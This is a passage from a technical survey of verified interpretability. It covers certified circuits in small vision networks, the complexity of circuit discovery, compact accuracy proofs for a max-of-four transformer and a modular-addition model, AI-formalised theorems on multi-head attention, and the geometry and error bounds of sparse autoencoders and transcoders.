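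Each search used three test images, all from one class if the task had classes. The sampling method checked the circuit only on these images, while the certified method checked it on every image in a small ball around each one. Both methods set everything outside the circuit to zero. Hadad and colleagues then used the verifier to check which of the circuits found by sampling were input-robust over the same balls.

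| Dataset | Components | Sampled: average size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified: average size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 3 min |

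All the certified circuits are robust by construction and only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but they take about 2,000 to 18,000 times longer to find. The robustness figures exclude the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the verifier timed out.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sampling method, which used no altered images. Testing each circuit on a few hundred points in the balls, or on inputs chosen to make it disagree with the network, would take little time and might remove many failures, but it wouldn't prove that none remained.

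The sizes stay similar only while the balls are small. On MNIST, when the radius increased from the table's 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For TaxiNet, doubling the radius to 0.01 brought the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit that large is almost the whole network, so certifying that it agrees with the network shows little.

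The choice of distance matters as well. Hadad and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with a more natural test, tied more closely to the label, which required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under this test, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits were robust, a much higher share than in the main experiment. Certification required circuits more than twice as large, with 12.0 neurons on average compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones.

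The baselines for patching-robustness are circuits found by zero patching and by mean patching, which replaces a component's activation with its average over 100 training examples.

| Dataset | Zero patching: size | Zero patching: robust | Mean patching: size | Mean patching: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 min |
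| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 min |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 min |

Mean patching was no more reliable overall than zero patching, though it is often seen as more realistic. The CIFAR-10 percentages are uncertain because the verifier timed out on 31 per cent of the circuits. With a strict tolerance of 0.1, the CIFAR-10 circuits contain about nine tenths of the filters, so they hardly simplify the network.

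On MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than the others, which seems surprising given their stricter guarantee. This is probably because, as in the two-neuron example, activations from nearby images are better substitutes than zeros or averages. With a radius of 0.005, the certified circuits shrank further, to 11.3 neurons, while those found by substituting zeros stayed at about 20.

### What the certificates leave out

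A certified circuit describes the network near three images. It may fail on a fourth image of the same digit, since balls of this size almost never contain a new test image. An input-robust circuit also depends on the patching value, so a certificate obtained by patching with zeros doesn't apply to patching with averages. Patching-robustness covers a range of values, but only those that arise near the chosen images.

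The certificates also concern neurons and filters, which need not correspond to features. For one CIFAR-10 image of a bird, Hadad and colleagues found that the certified circuit included a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. The filter responded strongly to the lower part of the image, where an adversarial change was concentrated, and they suggest that it may help stabilise the circuit there. This is a reasonable guess from one image. The certificate would be equally valid if the filter responded to several unrelated things, which superposition makes likely in larger networks.

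### The complexity of finding circuits

Better verifiers would speed up each check, but the number of possible circuits is a separate obstacle. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies a range of questions about circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers. It distinguishes circuits that match the full network on given inputs from circuits that match it on all possible inputs.

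| Task | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that, patched from another input, bring about that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
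| Find at most k neurons such that every sufficient circuit contains one of them | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decide whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit and a neuron it can't do without | polynomial time | open |
| Find k neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | polynomial time | open |

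The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, …?". Asking whether there is a small circuit that is faithful throughout a ball of inputs has this form. Such questions are probably harder than NP-complete problems, because checking even one proposed circuit means ruling out a counterexample among all the inputs. If a circuit only has to match the network on one input, a single run is enough to check it, so researchers could translate the search into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem and use existing solvers. There is probably no efficient translation for the version that covers all inputs.

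Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem also stays intractable under two common simplifications, limiting the network to a few layers and asking only for small circuits. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Like the hardness result for verification, these results concern the worst case, so trained networks might be easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

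The main relaxation they offer is quasi-minimality, which requires a faithful circuit to contain at least one neuron that it needs, though all its other neurons might be superfluous. If neurons are removed from the network one at a time, in any order, some removal must break the circuit, because the full network is faithful and the empty circuit isn't. A binary search finds such a point in about log₂ n checks for n neurons, which is at most six for the 34-neuron network. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal. Among the methods Hadad and colleagues tested, this one was the fastest and gave the largest circuits.

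Another relaxation is to test for redundancy only within a small set of neurons, by deciding whether the output is preserved when any k of them are removed. This is feasible however large the network is, because the time needed grows steeply only with the size of the set.

Adolfi and colleagues use these findings to explain why circuit discovery gives mixed results in practice. A popular algorithm by Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why some circuits work on the test data but fail elsewhere and contain many unnecessary parts.

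### Attempts on transformers

Hadad and colleagues did not certify any transformers, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still describes verified circuit discovery as limited to small models. Several 2026 papers get further by proving a different property or by applying the proof to a different object.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove that a circuit is stable when the examples used to find it change. They delete each example at random with probability p, run an ordinary discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the algorithm selects it with probability above a threshold τ. That decision is then stable under up to

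r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and r reached 59. The method needs no verifier, so it works on GPT-2 Small and on large image classifiers.

The theorem in the paper is that every decision stays exactly the same, but the formula supports only the slightly weaker claim that no majority is reversed, so the circuit can still change. Suppose the discovery algorithm always selects a component unless one particular image is present. Adding that image lowers the component's probability from 1 to 0.6. That is still a majority, but it is below the 0.95 threshold, so the method would now leave the component out.

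Stability also doesn't imply faithfulness, since an algorithm that ignored its data would be perfectly stable. On ImageNet, the certified circuits in ResNet-101 averaged 95 per cent accuracy, while the full network had 78 per cent. The circuits therefore often disagree with the network they are supposed to explain, though Anani and colleagues count the higher accuracy as a success. They also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, where a circuit that always predicted that class would score 100 per cent.

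*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports an exact result at the scale of GPT-2. The task is to close a quotation with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. To make the model easier to verify, Somani used piecewise linear functions in place of softmax and GELU, and removed layer normalisation after training. A search of this model found a circuit with 17 edges that was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For the similar task of matching brackets, only a circuit with all 144 attention heads was right on every prompt.

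Since the search had not found a small circuit that was always right, Somani built one. Somani replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs and retrained only those heads' remaining weights. Each program uses the tokens and their order to select which positions to read. The final circuit has three edges and uses one of these heads. The proof shows that the circuit picks the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, that each edge is necessary for half of them, and that the answer stays the same when each entry of the last activation vector changes by up to 0.01.

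Only the last of these statements covers a continuous region, which lies just before the output, where the scores are affine functions of the vector. The right mark y keeps its lead over the wrong mark t exactly when its margin exceeds ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁, where u_y and u_t are the weights that turn the vector into the two scores. The rest of the proof covers listed prompts, which a computer could check one by one. Somani says explicitly that the circuit belongs to the altered model. Before Somani installed the programs, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right with both of the heads they were to replace switched off, so it has another way to produce the same behaviour.

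*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with pretrained transformers and continuous regions of input, but proves less about each mechanism. It bounds a head's attention weights over a neighbourhood of one input. The lists of weights that fit these bounds and add up to 1 form a polytope. Optimising over this polytope can show that the head's most attended positions stay the same throughout the neighbourhood, or that a minimum share of its attention stays on the relevant words. Proving that a circuit of several heads matches the model would also require bounds on the vectors that the heads carry between positions and on what later layers do with them.

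## Turning a circuit explanation into a proof of accuracy

Certified circuits match a network only near a few chosen inputs. Gross and colleagues turn an explanation of how a whole network does its task into a lower bound on its accuracy over every possible input. They call the result a compact proof because a good explanation should make it much shorter than checking every input.

### The general argument and the run

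A compact proof combines a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's accuracy, for any weights the architecture allows. Running the program on a trained network therefore gives a lower bound on its accuracy. Because the argument holds for all weights, a mistaken circuit explanation can make the bound low but not false.

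Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run, since the argument is short by comparison. They measure its tightness by dividing the bound b by the true accuracy. A program that always returns zero needs no operations but gives a vacuous bound, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations. An explanation is useful if it allows a program to prove a bound above zero with fewer operations than running every input.

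Explanations usually leave out part of the network. Patching that part with zeros or averages tests the explanation only for those values. A proof has to hold whatever the unexplained part does, so C must use worst-case values for it. In the two-neuron network from earlier, y = 2h1 − h2, suppose we understand h1 but know only that h2 lies between 0 and 1. The best lower bound we can prove is y ≥ 2h1 − 1, even though h2 is zero on half of the square.

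The argument is about real numbers, but the computation uses rounded ones. Gross and colleagues outline how to bound the difference but leave doing so to future work.

### How the networks find the largest number

The case study uses the 151 transformers, mentioned earlier, that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and no MLP blocks, and its activation vectors have 32 entries. In training, each network saw less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs. Apart from small terms that depend on position, its score for an answer c on the input t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ is

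score(c) = Σ wᵢ V(tᵢ, c) + D(t₄, c),  where wᵢ = exp(a(t₄, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(a(t₄, tⱼ)).

The functions a, V and D are 64-by-64 tables, which we get by multiplying the network's weight matrices. Table a determines how much the head attends to each number, and V determines what it copies from them. Table D describes the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without passing through the head.

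Gross and colleagues examined one network closely and then checked that the others work the same way. The attention score a hardly depends on the last number, and it rises by about 1.24 whenever the attended number goes up by one. Since exp(1.24) is about 3.4, the head gives 30 about 3.4 times as much weight as 29. For each number above about 6, the copying table V scores that number higher than any other answer, by 21.7 on average. Copying can fail for smaller numbers, but only about one input in 7,000 has no number above 6. The direct path is weak, with entries of about 2.5.

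For the input 12, 30, 29, 5, these averages imply that the head gives 77 per cent of its weight to 30, 23 per cent to 29 and almost none to the others. So 30 leads 29 by (0.77 − 0.23) × 21.7, or about 12. For the input 30, 29, 29, 29, the head gives 53 per cent to 30 and 47 per cent to the three 29s together. The lead shrinks to about 1.5, which the direct path could overturn. The network has the least room for error when several numbers are just below the largest.

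### From 16.8 million inputs to 179,000 cases

The explanation cuts the number of cases because it splits the score into separate contributions. Let m be the largest number in the input and q the last one. The network is right if every wrong answer c scores less than m. For a given c, write v(t) = V(t, c) − V(t, m) and d = D(q, c) − D(q, m). The score of c minus the score of m is then Σ wᵢ v(tᵢ) + d. The weights add up to 1 and have the same positive denominator, so this is negative exactly when

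Σ (v(tᵢ) + d) · exp(a(q, tᵢ)) < 0.

Each position now contributes its own term to the sum. Suppose two positions hold the smaller numbers s and t. The sum for this input is the average of the sums for two other inputs, one with s in both positions and one with t in both. If both of those sums are negative, so is their average. We therefore need to check only *pure* inputs, which contain m, q and at most one other number, because a network that gets these right also gets every mixture of them right.

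This derivation leaves out the position terms, which Gross and colleagues handle by assuming the worst order of the numbers. They also explain why the proof has to use the fact that the attention weights are computed from the numbers. A simpler argument would assume that the head puts all its weight on the most harmful number, since a weighted average is never worse than its worst element. But a head that ignored the largest number would always be wrong, so the bound would be zero.

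To turn the checks into a bound, C counts inputs in groups. In one group, m = 50, q = 20, one of the first three positions holds 50, and the other two hold smaller numbers. C checks the group's 50 pure inputs. If 40 of them pass, the network is right on all 3 × 40² = 4,800 inputs whose two smaller numbers come from those 40. Over all groups, C checks about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

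The cubic proof, the shorter one mentioned earlier, takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, compared with 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) for brute force. Its average bound is 0.953, which is below the true accuracy partly because C counts an input as wrong if it contains any number whose pure input failed. The run also records which groups passed, so the same results can be used to bound the accuracy on a different distribution of inputs.

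The saving in computation grows quickly with input length. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and gives an average lower bound of 0.884 on accuracy. Computing the true accuracy exactly is infeasible. Gross and colleagues estimate it at 0.995 from samples, but sampling doesn't give the certainty that the compact proof does.

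### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

C can run in less than cubic time only if it avoids checking every combination of m, q and a third number. It can avoid this because the head gives so little attention to numbers far below the largest. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, copying the largest number usually gives it a lead of at least 7. A smaller number can raise a wrong answer by about 43 before weighting. After weighting by its attention relative to the largest number's, this falls to about 13 for a number one step below the largest, 1.1 for three steps and 0.3 for four.

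C therefore requires a gap between the largest number and the others, usually of one to five steps. It then assumes the worst case for what the head copies from any number below the gap. It counts every input with a number inside the gap as wrong, which is about 6.9 per cent of all inputs. The first program for finding good gaps took longer than brute force, but this doesn't count towards the length of the proof, because anyone who has the list of gaps can check the bound without repeating the search.

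C must also find the minimum of a sum without trying every combination. Suppose f(1) = 0 and f(2) = 10, while g(1) is 10 give or take 1 and g(2) is 0 give or take 1. The true minimum of f + g is 9 for either option. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because this uses option 1 for f and option 2 for g. Replacing g by its average for each option first gives a tighter bound. The sum of f and the average of g is 10 for both options, and g is never more than 1 below its average, so the bound is 10 − 1 = 9.

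Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick". It is always sound, but it helps only when one of the quantities varies little around its average. In the sub-cubic proof, it raises the bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

C can also use the attention table's simple structure. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size. For the attention table, the largest has size 7,800 and the next only 13, so two lists of 64 numbers, one of them nearly constant, almost entirely determine the 4,096 entries. C can compute the rank-one part exactly and bound the remainder. It can treat the direct path the same way.

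The table shows averages over the 151 networks. "Simple error bound" means that C bounds the remainder using only a singular value decomposition, not the more careful methods that Gross and colleagues developed.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 0.675 |
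| Low-rank attention, simple error bound | 2²² | 0.284 |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| Low-rank direct path, simple error bound | 2²¹ | 0.000003 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
| Attention without multiplying out the matrices | 2²¹ | 0.316 |

The bound of 0.000003 corresponds to about 57 inputs out of 16.8 million. These are probably inputs that repeat one number four times, which C can check directly. The direct path hardly affects the network's behaviour, but a poor bound on it is enough to ruin the proof.

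The low-rank proofs also don't save any operations at this size. They would save some with larger tables, but the savings would be limited because C still has to multiply out the copying table in full. Gross and colleagues know that this table copies numbers, but they don't understand how its factors produce the copying well enough to avoid the multiplication.

They tried 102 proof strategies and concluded that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The evidence is suggestive. Networks whose attention tables are closer to rank one tend to get higher bounds from proofs that rely on the rank-one approximation. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds. Across all strategies, however, proofs that use more of the explanation have worse bounds, as one would expect if every simplification loses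 something.

### Small errors that compound

The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. The attention table is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the largest rank-one parts from each matrix, and what remained looked like random noise. Multiplying the four remainders gives the unexplained part of the attention scores. C must bound how much these errors can differ between two numbers that the head might attend to.

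In the network they studied most closely, the true maximum difference is just under 1.85. The explained part of the score, measured on the same scale, rises by about 7 each time the attended number increases by one, so the error is too small to make the head attend more to 29 than to 30. But C can establish this maximum only by multiplying the matrices. The table shows what it can prove in other ways.

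| Method | Bound on the error | Equivalent in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out everything | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of the matrices, then bound the product of the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the product one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 14 steps, C can't rule out that the head attends more to 20 than to 30. A bound of 390 steps is useless because the numbers only span 63 steps.

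The bounds are loose because they ignore cancellation. Suppose each entry of the four matrices were +1 or −1 at random. Each entry of their product would then be a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, each +1 or −1. The terms would mostly cancel, so the sum would typically have a magnitude of about √32,768 ≈ 181. In the worst case, all the terms would have the same sign and the magnitude would be 32,768. Multiplying by another matrix of this width would make the ratio between the worst and typical cases about 5.7 times larger.

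For a network with many layers, the worst-case bound can therefore become vacuous even if every error is tiny. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the errors don't add up, and that the only way to confirm they don't is to do the full computation. If they are right, better interpretability would not solve the problem, because there would be no short explanation to find.

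### Estimates instead of bounds

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case analysis with a heuristic estimate of the typical case, citing Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu's *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The idea is to treat quantities as independent until someone finds an argument that they are related. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the max-of-four study, has continued to work on such estimates.

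For the attention errors, Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainder matrices with random numbers from a similar distribution and multiplied the resulting matrices. Over 100 trials, the maximum difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. That average is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than any bound that avoids multiplying out the real matrices.

But the estimate is also too low, by about four standard deviations, so it would be false as an upper bound. The remainders have some structure, with larger errors for larger numbers, perhaps because a large maximum tends to have more space below it and so training does less to remove the noise there.

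A heuristic estimate gives up the main advantage of a proof, which is that no later discovery can overturn it. New arguments can move the estimate in either direction. It is also least reliable when the weights contain a relation that nobody has noticed, such as one that produces a deliberately hidden behaviour or a rare failure, because it treats that relation as absent. Heuristic estimates may still be the best option for large networks, but they don't rule out the failures that people most want a proof to exclude.

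### Modular addition and MLP blocks

The max-of-four networks have no MLP blocks, which contain many of the parameters in ordinary transformers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a transformer with one ReLU layer. The model adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Its attention weights are fixed at ½, so the ReLU layer is the only nonlinear part.

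Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, so a has the angle θa, where θ is a multiple of 2π/59. Attention averages the points for a and b. The average points in the direction θ(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, at distance |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The ReLU layer then doubles the angle to θ(a + b), and the score for an answer c is

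|cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · cos(θ(a + b − c)).

The score is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59. The network uses several values of θ at once and adds the scores. For some pairs a and b, the first factor in the score is close to zero, and the network compensates by also using angles of 2θ.

What remained unexplained was how the ReLU layer doubles an angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that it does by running it on every input, which is a brute-force proof. Yip and colleagues found that almost every neuron works mainly with one value of θ and has its own phase φ. Write s for θ(a + b)/2. The neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s + φ)), and it adds to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(θc + 2φ). The phase on the output side is almost exactly twice the phase on the input side, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore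 approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(θc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the numerical integration taught at school.

This explanation leads to an error bound. The curve's slope is at most 2, so the height of a rectangle is wrong by at most twice the distance from its phase. With n evenly spaced neurons, the total error is at most 2π²/n. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the phases for one value of θ are 0.054 apart on average, which corresponds to about 116 neurons. If they were evenly spaced, the error would be at most 0.17, compared with an average size of 0.42 for the integral. The actual phases are less evenly spaced, which loosens the bound, but Yip and colleagues report that it is still non-vacuous. Computing it requires one pass through the neurons and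 the possible answers, rather than a run on every pair of inputs.

Here a wider layer gives a tighter bound because more neurons make narrower rectangles, whereas in the max-of-four networks, wider matrices made the worst case worse. Yip and colleagues avoid that problem because they know how the neurons' contributions fit together, so they don't have to assume that all the errors point the same way.

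The result is weaker than an accuracy bound. A bound counts as non-vacuous here if the error is smaller than the average size of the integral. An error nearly that large could still change the answer, especially when two answers have similar scores. The same structure was found in another 150 transformers, but all of these were trained on addition, where trigonometric identities give the exact answer. Few tasks are likely to have an explanation this neat.

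### Comparing explanations by their proofs

Compact proofs can also help when researchers disagree about how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes such a case. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as the rearrangements of a set of objects. Wu and colleagues then pointed out that the two papers gave incompatible explanations of the same model, though both explanations had seemed valid.

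Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to this task. To compare two explanations, researchers turn each into a program C and run both on the same network. An explanation is better by this standard if it gives a tighter bound with fewer operations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see the method as a test for any explanation of how a network works, however researchers arrived at it. They rate it above sparse autoencoders and ordinary circuit analysis on several criteria, including simplicity, though Jaburi has worked on compact proofs himself.

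The test is informative mainly when it succeeds. A tight bound from a short run shows that the explanation captures most of what matters for accuracy, but a loose bound may mean either that the explanation is wrong or that nobody has found a good way to bound the errors. In the max-of-four study, for example, the mean+diff trick doubled one of the bounds without changing the explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody knows how to get non-vacuous bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise. They list a forthcoming paper in which Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues fine-tune a network to match its interpretation. If the fine-tuning removes the unexplained noise, there are fewer errors to compound. The resulting proof would be about the fine-tuned network, just as Somani's proof is about a transformer with programmed attention heads. It would be useful only if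 one could deploy the fine-tuned network in place of the original.

### Proofs about attention written by AI

Gross and colleagues devised their arguments by hand, but AI can now do much of this work. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol how many attention heads a one-layer transformer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits. The model produced a series of theorems in about nine and a half hours without human help. It then took 22 minutes to formalise the core results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

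The central theorem gives an exact formula for what the heads can compute. A head's attention weight for a bit x has the form exp(κ + αx). Since x is either 0 or 1, the weight equals exp(κ) plus a constant times x, so it is affine in x. Each head therefore contributes a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both affine functions of the bits. The transformer's score is the sum of these fractions plus a constant, and the transformer answers yes when the score is positive.

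The denominators are positive, so multiplying the score by all of them doesn't change its sign. The same step simplified the max-of-four proof above. With H heads, the result is a polynomial of degree at most H, so a function that needs a higher-degree polynomial to get the signs right needs more than H heads.

If a function depends only on how many of its n input bits are 1, the exact number of heads needed is the number of times the answer changes as that count rises from 0 to n. The majority of three bits changes once, from no to yes, so it needs one head. Parity, or whether the count is odd, changes at every step and needs n heads. The question arose because, in a transformer trained on modular addition, parity had been hard to read from any one head's output but easy to read from all the heads together. The theorem shows that a single head could not have computed it.

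These theorems show what an architecture can compute with some choice of weights, not what any trained network does compute. A compact proof needs a general argument of this kind and also a computation on the weights of a particular network. AI makes the argument much easier to find and lets a computer check it. It could also help with steps that Gross and colleagues left undone, such as bounding the rounding errors.

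Having an AI write the argument doesn't by itself make C run faster. Any weight may affect the answer, so C generally has to read them all, and Yip and colleagues treat time proportional to the number of parameters as the lower limit. An AI might find a better explanation that allows a program closer to that limit. But if the errors in a network cancel for no particular reason, there is no better explanation, and C has to multiply the matrices or give a loose bound.

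## Guarantees for features found by sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Nobody can yet explain a large language model well enough to write a compact proof about it. Researchers instead list the features that seem active on a given text, usually by using a second, sparser network trained to imitate part of the model. A proof about such features also has to bound the difference between the two networks. Ladner and Althoff bound the largest difference over a region of activations, while Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bound an average difference over ordinary text.

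### How the stand-ins work

Let h be the activation vector at one layer of the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc),  SAE(h) = W_dec z + b_dec ≈ h.

The vector z has many more entries than h, but only a few are non-zero for any one input. An SAE that Ladner and Althoff examined in GPT-2 maps 768 activations to 24,576 units, of which about 74 are active on a typical input. Each unit stands for one feature. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of unit i, which determines how strongly the unit responds to h. Column i of W_dec is its decoder vector, the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction.

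A *transcoder* uses the same formula to approximate an MLP block's output from the block's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes it as a sparse approximation of the block. A transcoder thus describes a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes the model's state at one point. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders as predicting one layer's contribution to the outputs of all later MLP blocks.

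The function φ is usually ReLU, JumpReLU (which keeps only values above a threshold θ), or TopK (which keeps the K largest values). Training reduces the stand-in's squared error while the language model stays frozen. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a penalty on active units keeps z sparse.

Researchers use the extra network because single neurons respond to unrelated things and because, according to Ladner and Althoff, methods that trace circuits in the model itself don't yet scale to the largest models. But the reconstruction is never perfect, so anyone who traces a circuit through SAE features has to add an "error node" for whatever the SAE missed. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) notes that this node is often among the most important contributors to the result.

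### The cells of an SAE

An SAE is itself piecewise affine, so the polytope description applies to it. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, write S for the set of active units and P_S for the matching diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. The SAE is then

SAE(h) = W_dec P_S (W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

for every h that activates exactly the units in S. These vectors form a convex cell. With ReLU or JumpReLU, each unit contributes one linear inequality. With TopK, there is one inequality for each pair of a chosen and an unchosen unit, because the chosen one must have the larger value.

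The TopK cells have a neat geometric description. A Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. A *power diagram* also gives each centre μᵢ a weight αᵢ, and assigns h to the centre with the smallest ‖h − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ. Take each encoder vector wᵢ as a centre, with weight αᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖². Then

‖h − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖h‖² − 2(wᵢ·h + bᵢ).

Since ‖h‖² is the same for every unit, the unit with the largest value before φ has the nearest centre in this weighted sense. A TopK cell therefore contains the points that share the same K nearest centres, so the cells form a *Kth-order* power diagram. Budd and colleagues also prove the converse, that every such diagram gives the cells of some TopK SAE. The encoder alone determines the cells, so one could in principle choose its weights to produce a desired geometry.

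The earlier superposition example used three directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE uses them as both its encoder and decoder vectors, with K = 1 and no constants. The weights are equal, so the cells are three wedges, and the SAE projects each point onto the direction of its wedge. At h = (½, √3/2), on the wall between the first two wedges, both units have the value ½. Near this point, the SAE outputs about (½, 0) in the first wedge and about (−¼, √3/4) in the second, so a tiny change in h can change the output by about 0.87.

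Reconstructions from TopK and JumpReLU SAEs generally jump at the walls, but those from ReLU SAEs don't. Because h changes continuously, a jump forces the reconstruction to be wrong by at least half the jump's size on at least one side of the wall, which limits the error bounds anyone can prove.

This geometry makes exact proofs possible. An SAE's target is its own input h, so the error SAE(h) − h is affine in each cell, even if the surrounding language model uses GELU and attention. A linear program can find the largest error in the part of a cell that lies inside a given region. The difficulty is again the number of cells, since a TopK SAE with 131,072 units and K = 32 has about 10¹²⁸ possible active sets.

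The formula also implies a lower limit on the error. With 74 active units, the matrix W_dec P_S W_enc has rank at most 74, so a 768-dimensional activation vector can move in at least 694 independent directions without changing the reconstruction. If one cell contains the whole box in which each entry of h varies by up to r, then h can move either way along one of these directions until some entry has changed by r. The two resulting points differ by 2r in that entry but have the same reconstruction, so the entry must be wrong by at least r at one of them. Training cannot remove this error while so few units are active.

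Unlike groups of polytopes, an SAE has reusable parts, because every cell draws on the same decoder vectors. Budd and colleagues compare it with the most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder, which fits a separate set of directions to the data in each region. As a result, that autoencoder's fifth unit in one region is unrelated to its fifth unit in another. In a small test with 100 points in three clusters, the SAE's error fell between the error from replacing each point with its cluster's average and the error from fitting one separate direction to each cluster.

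### A bound on the largest gap

Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in *δ-equivalent* to the model on a set H of activation vectors if, for every h in H,

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ  or, for a transcoder,  ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ.

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry, so no entry may be wrong by more than δ. They call the stand-in faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but give no threshold.

H is the smallest box that contains the model's activations at chosen words when the text before them is paraphrased. The words come from 1,000 sentences in Wikipedia articles, one from each sentence, and each has many senses. The mildest paraphrases replace one word with a synonym, the next kind replaces every content word, and in the strongest a language model rewrites the sentence.

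They first tested whether the 20 strongest features stay the same throughout the box. They measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 20 that share s features score s/(40 − s), so 0.54 means about 14 shared features and 0.05 means about two. Each cell of the table gives the average score over all layers, then the score for the worst layer.

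| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All content words | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.38 |
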